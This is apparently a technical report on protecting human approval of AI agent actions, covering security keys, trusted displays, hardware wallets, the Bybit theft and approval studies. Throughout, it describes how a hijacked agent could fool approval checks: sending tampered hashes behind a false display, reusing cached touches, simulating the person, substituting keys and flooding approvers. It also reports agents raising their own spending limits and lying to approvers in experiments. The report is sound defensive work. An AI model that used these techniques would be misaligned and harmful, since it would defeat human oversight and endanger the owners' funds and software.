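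A person can't tell from a hash which file it represents. If a hijacked laptop displays "release 2.1" but sends the security key the hash of a tampered file, the developer's touch produces a valid signature on the tampered file. The relying party then has sound evidence that someone touched the key to sign that hash, but the developer meant to approve the real release 2.1.

### Input that bypasses the computer

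Even a check that a person is present can't prove approval if the person's answer reaches the device through the agent's computer, because software there can send the same answer. In 2015, NIST described this problem in the identity cards of US federal employees. Government rules require an "explicit user action" for every signature, so the card requires a PIN each time. But the rules don't require card readers to have their own keypads. When the PIN comes from the computer, the card can't distinguish a PIN a person just typed from one the computer stored earlier.

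Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link that avoids the problem. On an iPhone with Face ID, the user confirms an Apple Pay payment by double-pressing the side button, which signals the Secure Enclave without going through the operating system. Apple says that even software with administrator access or control of the kernel can't fake this signal. The link exists on every iPhone since the iPhone X and every Mac with Apple chips. An agent that gained administrator access to such a Mac would still need a person to confirm.

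A wire isn't strictly necessary. Gruber (2021) points out that Apple's Magic Keyboard with Touch ID has no Secure Enclave and communicates wirelessly with the one in the Mac, which contradicts Apple's description of a physical link. The connection can still be safe if the keyboard and the Secure Enclave authenticate their messages with keys the operating system can't use. Malware might try to pair a fake keyboard, but Apple requires a secure-intent confirmation to complete the pairing.

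Hardware wallets have their own buttons for the same reason. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) describes two arrangements in Ledger's products. On the Nano X, a small controller chip runs the buttons and screen, and the secure element checks that chip's software every time the device starts. On the Flex and Stax, the secure element controls the touchscreen directly.

A button press conveys only a yes, so the person has to rely on a screen to know what they are approving. If the agent controls that screen, it can misrepresent the request. With a trusted keypad, the person can type the amount and the recipient into the device itself. The device then signs what they typed, so a false display on the laptop doesn't change what they approved.

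### One touch, many signatures

A YubiKey can require a touch before it uses a signing key. Yubico's *PIV PIN, touch and bio policies* lists three settings: "never", "always" and "cached". With the "cached" setting, one touch covers every request in the next 15 seconds. The default is "never", according to Yubico's *Enum TouchPolicy*.

Suppose the developer has chosen the cached setting and touches the key to sign the release file. A hijacked agent then sends more requests. At a tenth of a second per signature, it could get about 150 more signatures before the 15-second cache expires. The developer was there and touched the key willingly, but agreed to only one signature.

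People choose the cached setting because touching the device for every operation is tiresome. Administrators at the Tor Project, which develops an anonymity network, call this "absolutely painful" when they have to re-sign many commits at once. Yubico's *Setting Touch Policy* advises against the always setting on Windows, where one login may need several operations in quick succession.

The "always" setting limits the agent to one signature per touch but doesn't ensure that each touch approves the signature the developer intended. An agent could submit the hash of a tampered file just before the hash of the genuine file. The developer touches the key, finds it waiting for another touch, and may assume that the first touch failed.

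Login sessions can extend the 15 seconds to hours or days. Ledger's *Security Key* explains that an agent can use a session a person has opened but can't open one alone. Ledger recommends this as a direct way to require a human in the loop. It prevents an agent from logging in with a stolen password, but it proves only that the person was present at login. Unless the service requires another touch, an agent in the session can publish a tampered release while the developer is asleep.

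### The flow from IBM, Auth0 and Yubico

A company can instead ask for a touch at each important action. In March 2026, IBM, the login provider Auth0 and Yubico announced a system for this, as Lagonsin (2026), in *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions*, reported. IBM uses a $500,000 transfer as an example:

1. An agent on IBM's watsonx.ai platform proposes the transfer.
2. A policy engine checks it against the company's rules. Routine actions go ahead, but this one needs approval.
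3. Auth0 sends a request to the responsible person by a separate route, using a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The request reads "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X."
4. The person reviews the request and touches a YubiKey to approve it.

If the request appears on a separate phone that the agent can't reach, injected text on the laptop can't change what the person reads. The touch proves that somebody was at the key, and a PIN or fingerprint adds evidence of who it was.

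IBM also claims non-repudiation, which it describes as clear proof that a specific person authorised the action. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a Yubico product manager adds that the signature is mathematically bound to the specific approval request. But a YubiKey has no screen, so the person reads the request on another device. An agent that controls that device can have the key sign a different transfer from the one displayed, as the hijacked laptop did with the tampered file. IBM's claim is therefore too strong unless the company can also show that the agent did not control the screen.

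Newer firmware makes it easier to sign individual actions. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 ships hardware-backed authorization for AI agent workflows* calls the result proof that a particular person, physically present, "signed off on a specific action". The firmware builds partly on a signing extension to the passkey standard that is still a developer preview. But a firmware update can't add a screen, so the person still has to trust another device to display the action correctly.

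### Two conditions for a sound approval

Breckenridge and colleagues define what an approval must guarantee when the agent controls the person's computer. They call this guarantee inalienable human-in-the-loop, or I-HITL. Their model has a person, the computer, and an honest service that carries out exactly what the person approved. All messages between the person and the service pass through the computer.

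At enrolment, the service obtains a verification key *vk*. For each later action *m*, it receives a proof *π* and computes Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*), where 1 means accept and 0 means reject. The protocol must have two properties:

- Completeness: if everyone follows the protocol and the person approves *m*, the result is 1.
- Approval-binding: whatever the agent does, if it can produce an *m* and a *π* that give 1, the person saw a request for *m* and approved it.

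A service that rejects everything satisfies approval-binding but is useless, while one that accepts everything is complete but unsafe.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can have both properties if the person has only the agent's computer:

1. The agent runs a simulation that follows the protocol as the person would.
2. It sends the simulation every message meant for the person.
3. The simulation approves *m*, and the agent forwards the answer to the service.
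4. The service receives exactly the messages that an honest approval would produce. Completeness requires it to accept them.

So the service accepts an action that the person never saw. The proof assumes that the person starts with no secret, so the agent can read everything that later goes into the person's answers. A password helps only until the person first types it, because the agent can copy it then. In the group's experiments, agents often raised their own spending limits when they could reach the approval channel.

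### Why a trusted device may not be enough

The remedy is a trusted entity, usually a separate device that the agent doesn't control and that can keep secrets and sign messages. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a sound protocol then exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- Person and device: the device can show the person something the agent can't read, or the person can give the device an answer the agent can't forge.
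- Device and service: the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge.

A screen that the agent can't read can replace a trusted button. The device displays the action with a fresh random code, and the person approves by typing the code into the laptop. The agent has to pass the code to the device, but doesn't have it until the person types it. The proof assumes that nobody can guess the code, so a real device would need long codes or a limit on wrong attempts.

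The connection between device and service is easier to overlook. Suppose the developer enrols a good device, with its own screen and buttons, through the laptop. The device generates a key pair and sends out the public key, but a hijacked agent replaces that key with its own. The service registers the agent's key, so the agent can then sign approvals without the device.

An attestation of the key prevents this substitution, because the agent can't produce the manufacturer's signature for its own key. But the attestation doesn't show who owns the device, and an outside attacker may own a genuine one. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the service links the device to the right person at enrolment, for example in a session before the agent took control of the computer.

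The owner may also want the agent to approve its own actions, either to save effort or to be able to blame the agent later. If the owner can copy the device's key into the agent's software, the service can't tell the agent's approvals from the owner's. Breckenridge and colleagues call a method strong if it prevents this kind of cheating and weak if it works only when the owner is honest. A strong method needs an attestation that even the owner can't extract the key.

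### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these conditions to devices and approval methods already in use:

| Device or method | I-HITL | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen and keypad | Strong | Own screen and buttons, and an attested key that can't leave |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax with a purpose-built app | Strong | Own screen and input, and an attested key that can't leave |
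| Ledger Nano X with a key derived from its recovery seed | Weak | The owner can copy the seed into other software |
| Security key without a screen, such as a YubiKey | Neither | The computer decides what the person sees |
| World app, which checks that users are distinct people | Neither | Software can imitate the tap that confirms a request |
| Duo Mobile, which asks for approval on a phone | Neither | The service gets no attestation of the key |
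| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Neither | A code works for any action |
| Code by SMS or email | Neither | An agent with access to the messages can read the code |

The screenless security key can't prove that a person approved an action, even though it can attest its key and never exports it. The Talisman uses the same passkey standard but can prove approval, because the service puts the action into the challenge, the Talisman displays it on its own screen, and the person confirms by entering a PIN on its keypad. Banks and companies issue the Talisman to their own customers.

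The strong rating for Ledger's devices reflects what the hardware could support, since Ledger's current apps don't work this way. Duo's Android version would also rate as strong if a service trusted Duo to reject unattested keys, show the exact text and report each answer honestly, but the service can't verify any of this itself. The ratings come from an analysis of each design, based partly on public documentation, so a flaw in an actual product could still invalidate a good rating.

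### Countersign, a phone prototype

Breckenridge and colleagues also built an approval system called Countersign, which runs on ordinary Android phones and iPhones. On Android it works as follows:

1. At enrolment, the service sends a random challenge.
2. The app generates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and returns the public key with an attestation. Google separately certifies that the app is genuine and the operating system unmodified.
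3. For each action, the app displays the service's request and checks that no other app is covering it.
4. The person approves with a fingerprint or another biometric check. The sensor reports to the secure hardware, which allows the key to sign once.
5. The key signs the exact text on the screen, and the service verifies the signature.

In the release example, an agent that had taken over the laptop would also have to either take over the developer's phone or persuade the developer to approve the wrong file. The core of the service is about 800 lines of code, and the core of each phone app is about 150, not counting parts such as the user interface.

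The iPhone version relies on more assumptions. Apple's attestation doesn't show whether someone has jailbroken the phone, which means removing its built-in restrictions. The key that Apple attests also can't require a biometric check, so the app creates a second key that does and uses the first to sign the second key's public key. The service then has to trust that the app made the second key require the check.

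On both phones, the secure hardware records that a biometric check succeeded but not what was on the screen, so the proof depends on the operating system displaying the right text. Android's check of the operating system was made at the last restart, so it would miss an attacker who took control afterwards. On an iPhone, the evidence dates from when the user enrolled. The prototype cannot recover a key, so someone who loses the phone has to enrol again.

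### Robot fingers and unread requests

The proofs assume that an agent can't physically operate a device. An owner could break this assumption by setting up a motor to press the button. Breckenridge and colleagues consider having to do this a significant barrier, and the owner could hardly claim afterwards not to have known about the motor. The assumption is less safe in a laboratory where an agent already controls a robotic arm that can reach a device with a plain button. A fingerprint check would make such an attack harder.

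An agent can also misuse genuine approvals. The basic model ignores replay, so a proof for a $50 payment might work twice unless the service includes a unique number in each request. The agent can also withhold approvals. If the developer approves withdrawing release 2.0 and publishing 2.1, the agent might deliver only the approval for the withdrawal, leaving customers with nothing to install. Each proof would be valid, so the service would have to treat the two steps as one action to prevent this.

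The model also doesn't cover people who approve without reading. Under the model, a person has approved *m* if they received the request and answered yes, even if they never looked at the file name. Ganesan says that user studies must establish whether people review such prompts carefully. A strong method still settles who is responsible, because a developer who approved a tampered release without reading the request can't later claim that the agent approved it.

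## Showing the person exactly what will be signed

Even someone who reads a request carefully can approve the wrong action if the screen shows a false description of it, as can happen on a hijacked laptop. A trusted display is a screen that neither the agent nor its host computer can write to or imitate. It usually belongs to a separate device, such as a hardware wallet, whose own software draws the text.

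The action the person sees, the action the key signs, and the action the service carries out have to be the same. If a laptop displays release 2.1 but sends the key the hash of another file, the key signs something the person didn't see. If a payment service takes an approval for $50 and then pays whatever amount the agent sends next, the payment may differ from the one the key signed. The text on the screen also has to distinguish one action from another. If two firms can both register as "Acme Hosting", a screen that shows only the name doesn't tell the person which firm will be paid.

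### "What you see is what you sign"

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen discussed this requirement in their 1998 paper "WYSIWYS?", short for "what you see is what you sign". A signature covers a file's bytes, but the signer sees only how a program displays them. For example, a document with an automatic date field can show a new date every day while its bytes and signature stay the same.

European payment rules from 2018 apply the idea to bank transfers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the payer must see the amount and the payee, and that the code authorising the payment must be linked to both. Changing either invalidates the code.

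Hardware wallets have the same requirement. Rashid (2018), who examined Ledger's devices, describes the company's 2014 HW.1 wallet as dangerous to use because it had no trusted display or buttons. Its owner had to trust what the computer showed about each transaction. The 2016 Nano S added a trusted display and buttons.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people's signatures and managed it through a website run by another company, Safe. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the code that the website delivered to Bybit.

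The signers saw a routine transfer in their browsers, to the wallet Bybit used for daily business. They actually signed an instruction to replace the program controlling the main wallet with one the attackers had written. The signers kept their keys in hardware devices, but the devices showed technical data that didn't make the switch apparent, so the signers approved the instruction believing it was the transfer they had seen in the browser.

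No key leaked, and every signature was valid. Requiring several signatures didn't help because all the signers relied on the same altered website. Cryptoast's *La signature en clair débarque nativement sur Ethereum* attributes the theft to blind signing, or approving data the signer can't read. A hijacked agent that prepares transactions for a person to sign could mislead that person in the same way.

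### Transaction descriptions in words

Blind signing is common on Ethereum, the blockchain in the Bybit case, because many transactions call smart contracts. To send 100 units of the digital dollar USDT, a wallet signs data that begins with a9059cbb, the code for "transfer". Next come the recipient's address and the amount, which the contract counts in millionths of a USDT. The amount is therefore 100,000,000, which appears in base 16 as 5f5e100. Few people could check this on a small screen.

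ERC-7730 is an open standard for translating such data. Ledger's documentation explains how it works:

1. The author of a contract writes a descriptor, a file that gives each function and each value a readable name and format.
2. The author publishes the file in an open registry.
3. When somebody is about to sign, the wallet software fetches the matching descriptor.
4. The device uses it to display, for instance, "Send 100 USDT" and the recipient's address. The transaction itself doesn't change.

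Ledger introduced the method in 2023 as Clear Signing, and the Ethereum Foundation launched it across the network in May 2026.

The signer now has to trust whoever wrote the descriptor. The author of a fraudulent contract could label a function that empties the wallet "Claim refund", and an honest author could leave out a value that turns out to matter. Registry operators therefore have to check the descriptors they accept, and the device has to check that a descriptor is genuine and belongs to the right contract.

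Whether a descriptor reaches the device also depends on software outside it. Ledger's security team says in Protos' *Ledger’s SDK snitched users’ transaction data and device info* that the descriptor files are too big for the device, so wallet apps by default send transaction details to Ledger's servers to find the right one. Ledger says it keeps none of this data. According to Ledger's guide for wallet developers, the device falls back to blind signing if no descriptor exists. A hijacked computer could presumably cause the same fallback by withholding the file.

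Descriptors alone might not have prevented the Bybit theft, since the attackers had no reason to publish an accurate one for their own contract. A rule against signing anything the device can't display in readable form would have stopped the transaction, if the signers had followed it.

### Faults in trusted screens

A trusted display also depends on the device's own software. Ledger's devices are built to show owners exactly what they will sign, but in August 2026 the company published three security bulletins about apps that failed to do this (Ledger, 2026). In the first case, a computer could change what the device was about to sign after the owner had seen it. In the second, the device displayed one operation while its signature authorised a long list of them. In the third, the device signed a spending permission without displaying it.

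Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw* reports no confirmed losses from the first flaw as of late August. Ledger patched that flaw in August and fixed the second in version 1.22.3 of its Ethereum app. An owner who hasn't installed the updates may still be exposed.

A screen can also reveal too much. In October 2026, Ledger confirmed that someone had hidden an extra circuit in devices sold by CryptoBilis, a reseller in Southeast Asia. The circuit captured the 24-word recovery phrase during set-up and sent it over the mobile network, as The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026) reports. That phrase encodes the master seed, so the thieves could rebuild the wallets elsewhere without altering any transactions on the original devices.

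Outside researchers put the losses at $86 million to $93 million, an estimate Ledger has not verified. According to Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026), one buyer of a tampered device said it passed Ledger's authenticity check because its security chip was real. Chip attestation doesn't cover the wires between the chip and the screen.

### What an agent can do with Ledger Agent Stack

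In July 2026, Ledger released Agent Stack, an open-source toolkit for connecting agents to its devices. It includes the Wallet CLI, a command-line program that agents can run. Ledger's guide groups the program's commands by whether they involve the device.

The owner connects the device once for each network so that the program can list the accounts and store their addresses on the computer. After that, the agent can read balances, past transactions and investment yields without the device. Ledger describes these read commands as safe for an untrusted agent. They don't put the money at risk, but a hijacked agent could still tell a stranger how much the owner has.

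The agent can also prepare transfers, currency swaps and deposits. A transfer takes four steps:

1. The agent enters the account, the recipient and the amount. It can first request an estimate of the fee, which doesn't involve the device.
2. The program prints the details on the computer and sends the transaction to the device.
3. The person reads the details on the device's own screen and approves or rejects them there.
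4. If the person approves, the device signs and the program submits the transaction to the network.

A tester quoted in Ledger's *Stay in control of your keys* describes a malicious invoice that replaced a supplier's address. The invoice fooled the agent, but the device displayed the address that would actually receive the money, and the tester rejected the payment. This anecdote comes from the seller's page, and the check worked because the tester noticed that the address was wrong. An operator with only the invoice for comparison would see the same address on the invoice and the device.

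Ledger offers Agent Intent for agents that run on a remote computer. The agent registers once, then queues proposals, such as a $200 swap every Friday, for the owner to review later on the device. Tessl's *wallet-cli-usage*, a registry copy of Ledger's instructions for agents, says the agent can propose payments and swaps without the device but never submits them to the network.

The key ring, which encrypts files such as stored credentials, is an exception because it needs the device only during set-up. After that, decryption takes a password and a network connection. Ledger tells owners to keep the password in the operating system's key store and never let the agent handle it, but admits that another process running as the same user can read the password while a command runs. An agent that can run the decryption command can therefore obtain the credentials without anyone touching the device.

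### What Ledger has released

Ledger's announcements mix finished products with plans, and some dates have slipped:

| Component | Purpose | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet CLI, enterprise tools, developer instructions | Let agents read accounts and prepare transactions | Released in July |
| OpenPGP and Security Key apps | Encrypt secrets and protect logins | Released in July |
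| Agent Intent | Queues proposals for later approval | Announced as available on 15 October |
| Agent identity anchored in hardware | Shows which agent is acting | Planned for the second quarter, still to come in July |
| Agent policies | Let an agent act alone within limits | Planned for the third quarter, "coming soon" on a page from late October |
| Proof of human | Shows that a real person is behind an agent | Planned for the fourth quarter |
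| Ledger Atom | Phone-like device for approvals and everyday apps | Expected in summer 2027 |

The same October page also listed Agent Intent as "coming soon", a week after Ledger (2026) announced it was available. By November, Ledger's documentation included instructions for using it and a notice that the tools are in early development and may change. Policies matter most for unattended work, because until they are available, every payment through these tools needs a person.

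The Atom will run ordinary Android apps on the device that also displays approvals, so an app might try to imitate the approval screen. A plain hardware wallet avoids this problem. Ledger's answer is a bar at the top of the device that shows whether it is in its secure mode, but owners would have to remember to look at it.

### Foundation's Passport

Foundation, the maker of KeyOS, wants people to use the trusted display on its Passport wallet for more than money. Foundation's *The Missing AI Layer Is Not Security. It's Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software deployment. A person would approve the deployment on a screen showing the exact code version, where it will run, the risk level and the related work ticket. The device should also produce a receipt recording who approved what.

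That is closer to the release example than anything in Ledger's toolkit, which mainly handles cryptocurrency. But Foundation presents the deployment as hypothetical and reports no tests of it. A device also can't determine how risky a deployment is, so another system would have to supply that line of text, and the person would have to trust it.

### Binding approval to the effect

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of the displayed text matters. Their own design uses effect binding, which means that an approval covers every detail of one action and works for no other. A gateway on a separate computer handles each request:

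1. It converts the agent's request into a standard record Δ, with the tool, every value and every recipient.
2. It computes the hash *h* = *H*(Δ).
3. It writes an approval card from Δ and displays it on the person's phone. Any explanation from the agent goes in a box marked as untrusted.
4. If the person agrees, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that contains *h*.
5. The gateway carries out the stored Δ, whatever the agent sends afterwards.

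They compared this with simpler designs, each of which leaves something out:

| What the person sees and does | What the design omits |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the rules allow the action | Every protection |
| Answers "yes" in the agent's own chat | Independence from the agent |
| Approves a card on a separate device, in the agent's words | A trusted description |
| Approves a whole session with a passkey | Binding to one action, and single use |
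| Enters a one-time code | Binding to one action, and a record others can verify |
| Signs a card with only the payee and amount | The remaining details |
| Approves a trusted card on the agent's computer | Independence if that computer is compromised, and a record others can verify |
| Approves the full card on a phone | None of these |

In the tests, a hijacked agent tried to get approval for one action and carry out another. Changing an action after its approval always worked when the approval covered a whole session, and never worked against the full design.

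The description shown to the approver mattered just as much. In 609 cases where the agent lied about what it was doing, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver read the agent's words and 3% when it read the trusted card. This approver was a program that compared the text perfectly with the task. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. When the trusted card appeared alongside that explanation, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%.

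Some companies now have language models approve actions, so the researchers also tested 15 models as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked suspicious.

A trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as the phone in nearly every test, but only because the researchers never let the agent take over that computer's display. Every approver was a program, so the results are not direct evidence about people. They suggest, however, that moving a prompt to a phone achieves little if the agent still writes the text.

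### 2,000 changed lines

A payment fits on a small screen because a few values describe it completely, but a software release can be much longer. If release 2.1 changes 2,000 lines of code, a device that displays ten lines at a time would need 200 screens, and nobody will review the release this way when reading 100 lines an hour would take 20 hours.

The device can instead show the file's hash, which is 64 hexadecimal characters long. The developer compares it with the hash from the place where people reviewed and built the code, and so has to trust that place. If the developer reads the comparison hash from the agent's laptop, a hijacked agent can display the tampered file's hash there, and the two will match.

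People also tend to compare only the beginning and end of a long hash. If they check four characters at each end, those eight characters have 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. An attacker can vary unimportant bytes in the tampered file until all eight match, which takes an ordinary computer minutes at most. The attacker can't do this for all 64 characters, so the comparison has to cover the whole hash, and a machine does that better than a person.

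A better arrangement is for the build server to sign a short statement containing the project, the version, the file's hash and the names of the reviewers. The signing device checks the server's signature, compares the full hash itself, and displays:

Sign release 2.1 of this project? Previous release: 2.0. Reviewed by two people. File matches the build.

The developer can read this in a few seconds and notice that nobody planned a release today. But the screen can't show malicious code that both reviewers missed, and what it displays is now only as reliable as the build server.

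### How many prompts remain

People stop reading prompts when they see too many of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. It also found that new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. The important measure is the share of malicious requests that people catch, which an overall approval rate doesn't show.

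The number of prompts is easier to estimate. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests on 97 harmless tasks, their design produced an average of 0.75 prompts per task. An operator who gives an agent 40 tasks a day would therefore see

40 × 0.75 = 30 prompts a day

The average ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the type of work, so the total could be anywhere from 12 to 64. Now suppose that spending caps and similar limits handle the routine requests. Anthropic said in 2025 that a sandbox, which lets Claude Code act freely inside set boundaries, removed 84% of prompts in its own use. At that rate,

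30 × (1 − 0.84) ≈ 5 prompts a day

If each request takes half a minute, the operator's time falls from 15 minutes to two and a half. The two figures come from different kinds of work, and the 0.75 already leaves out requests that the gateway's rules allowed, so five requests may be an underestimate. Ten such agents would bring the total back to about 50 requests.

When a limit lets an action through without a prompt, nobody checks that action. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who grows more careless with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway prompted for every action and in 62% when it never prompted. Prompting only about amounts and new payees gave 31%, but most of those successes were actions that the rules allowed without a prompt. The ranking of these policies changes with the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation doesn't show which is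 best.

A hijacked agent can also deliberately tire the person approving its requests by sending one after another. The researchers' gateway allowed one waiting card per session and locked the agent out after three refusals, yet flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated reader who sometimes missed details. The researchers could measure flooding in seven other approval mechanisms, none of which limited it.

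A weekly release adds very little to the operator's total. Its prompt should still look different from the routine ones, and preferably appear on a different device, so that the developer doesn't approve a release out of habit after a morning of approving small payments.
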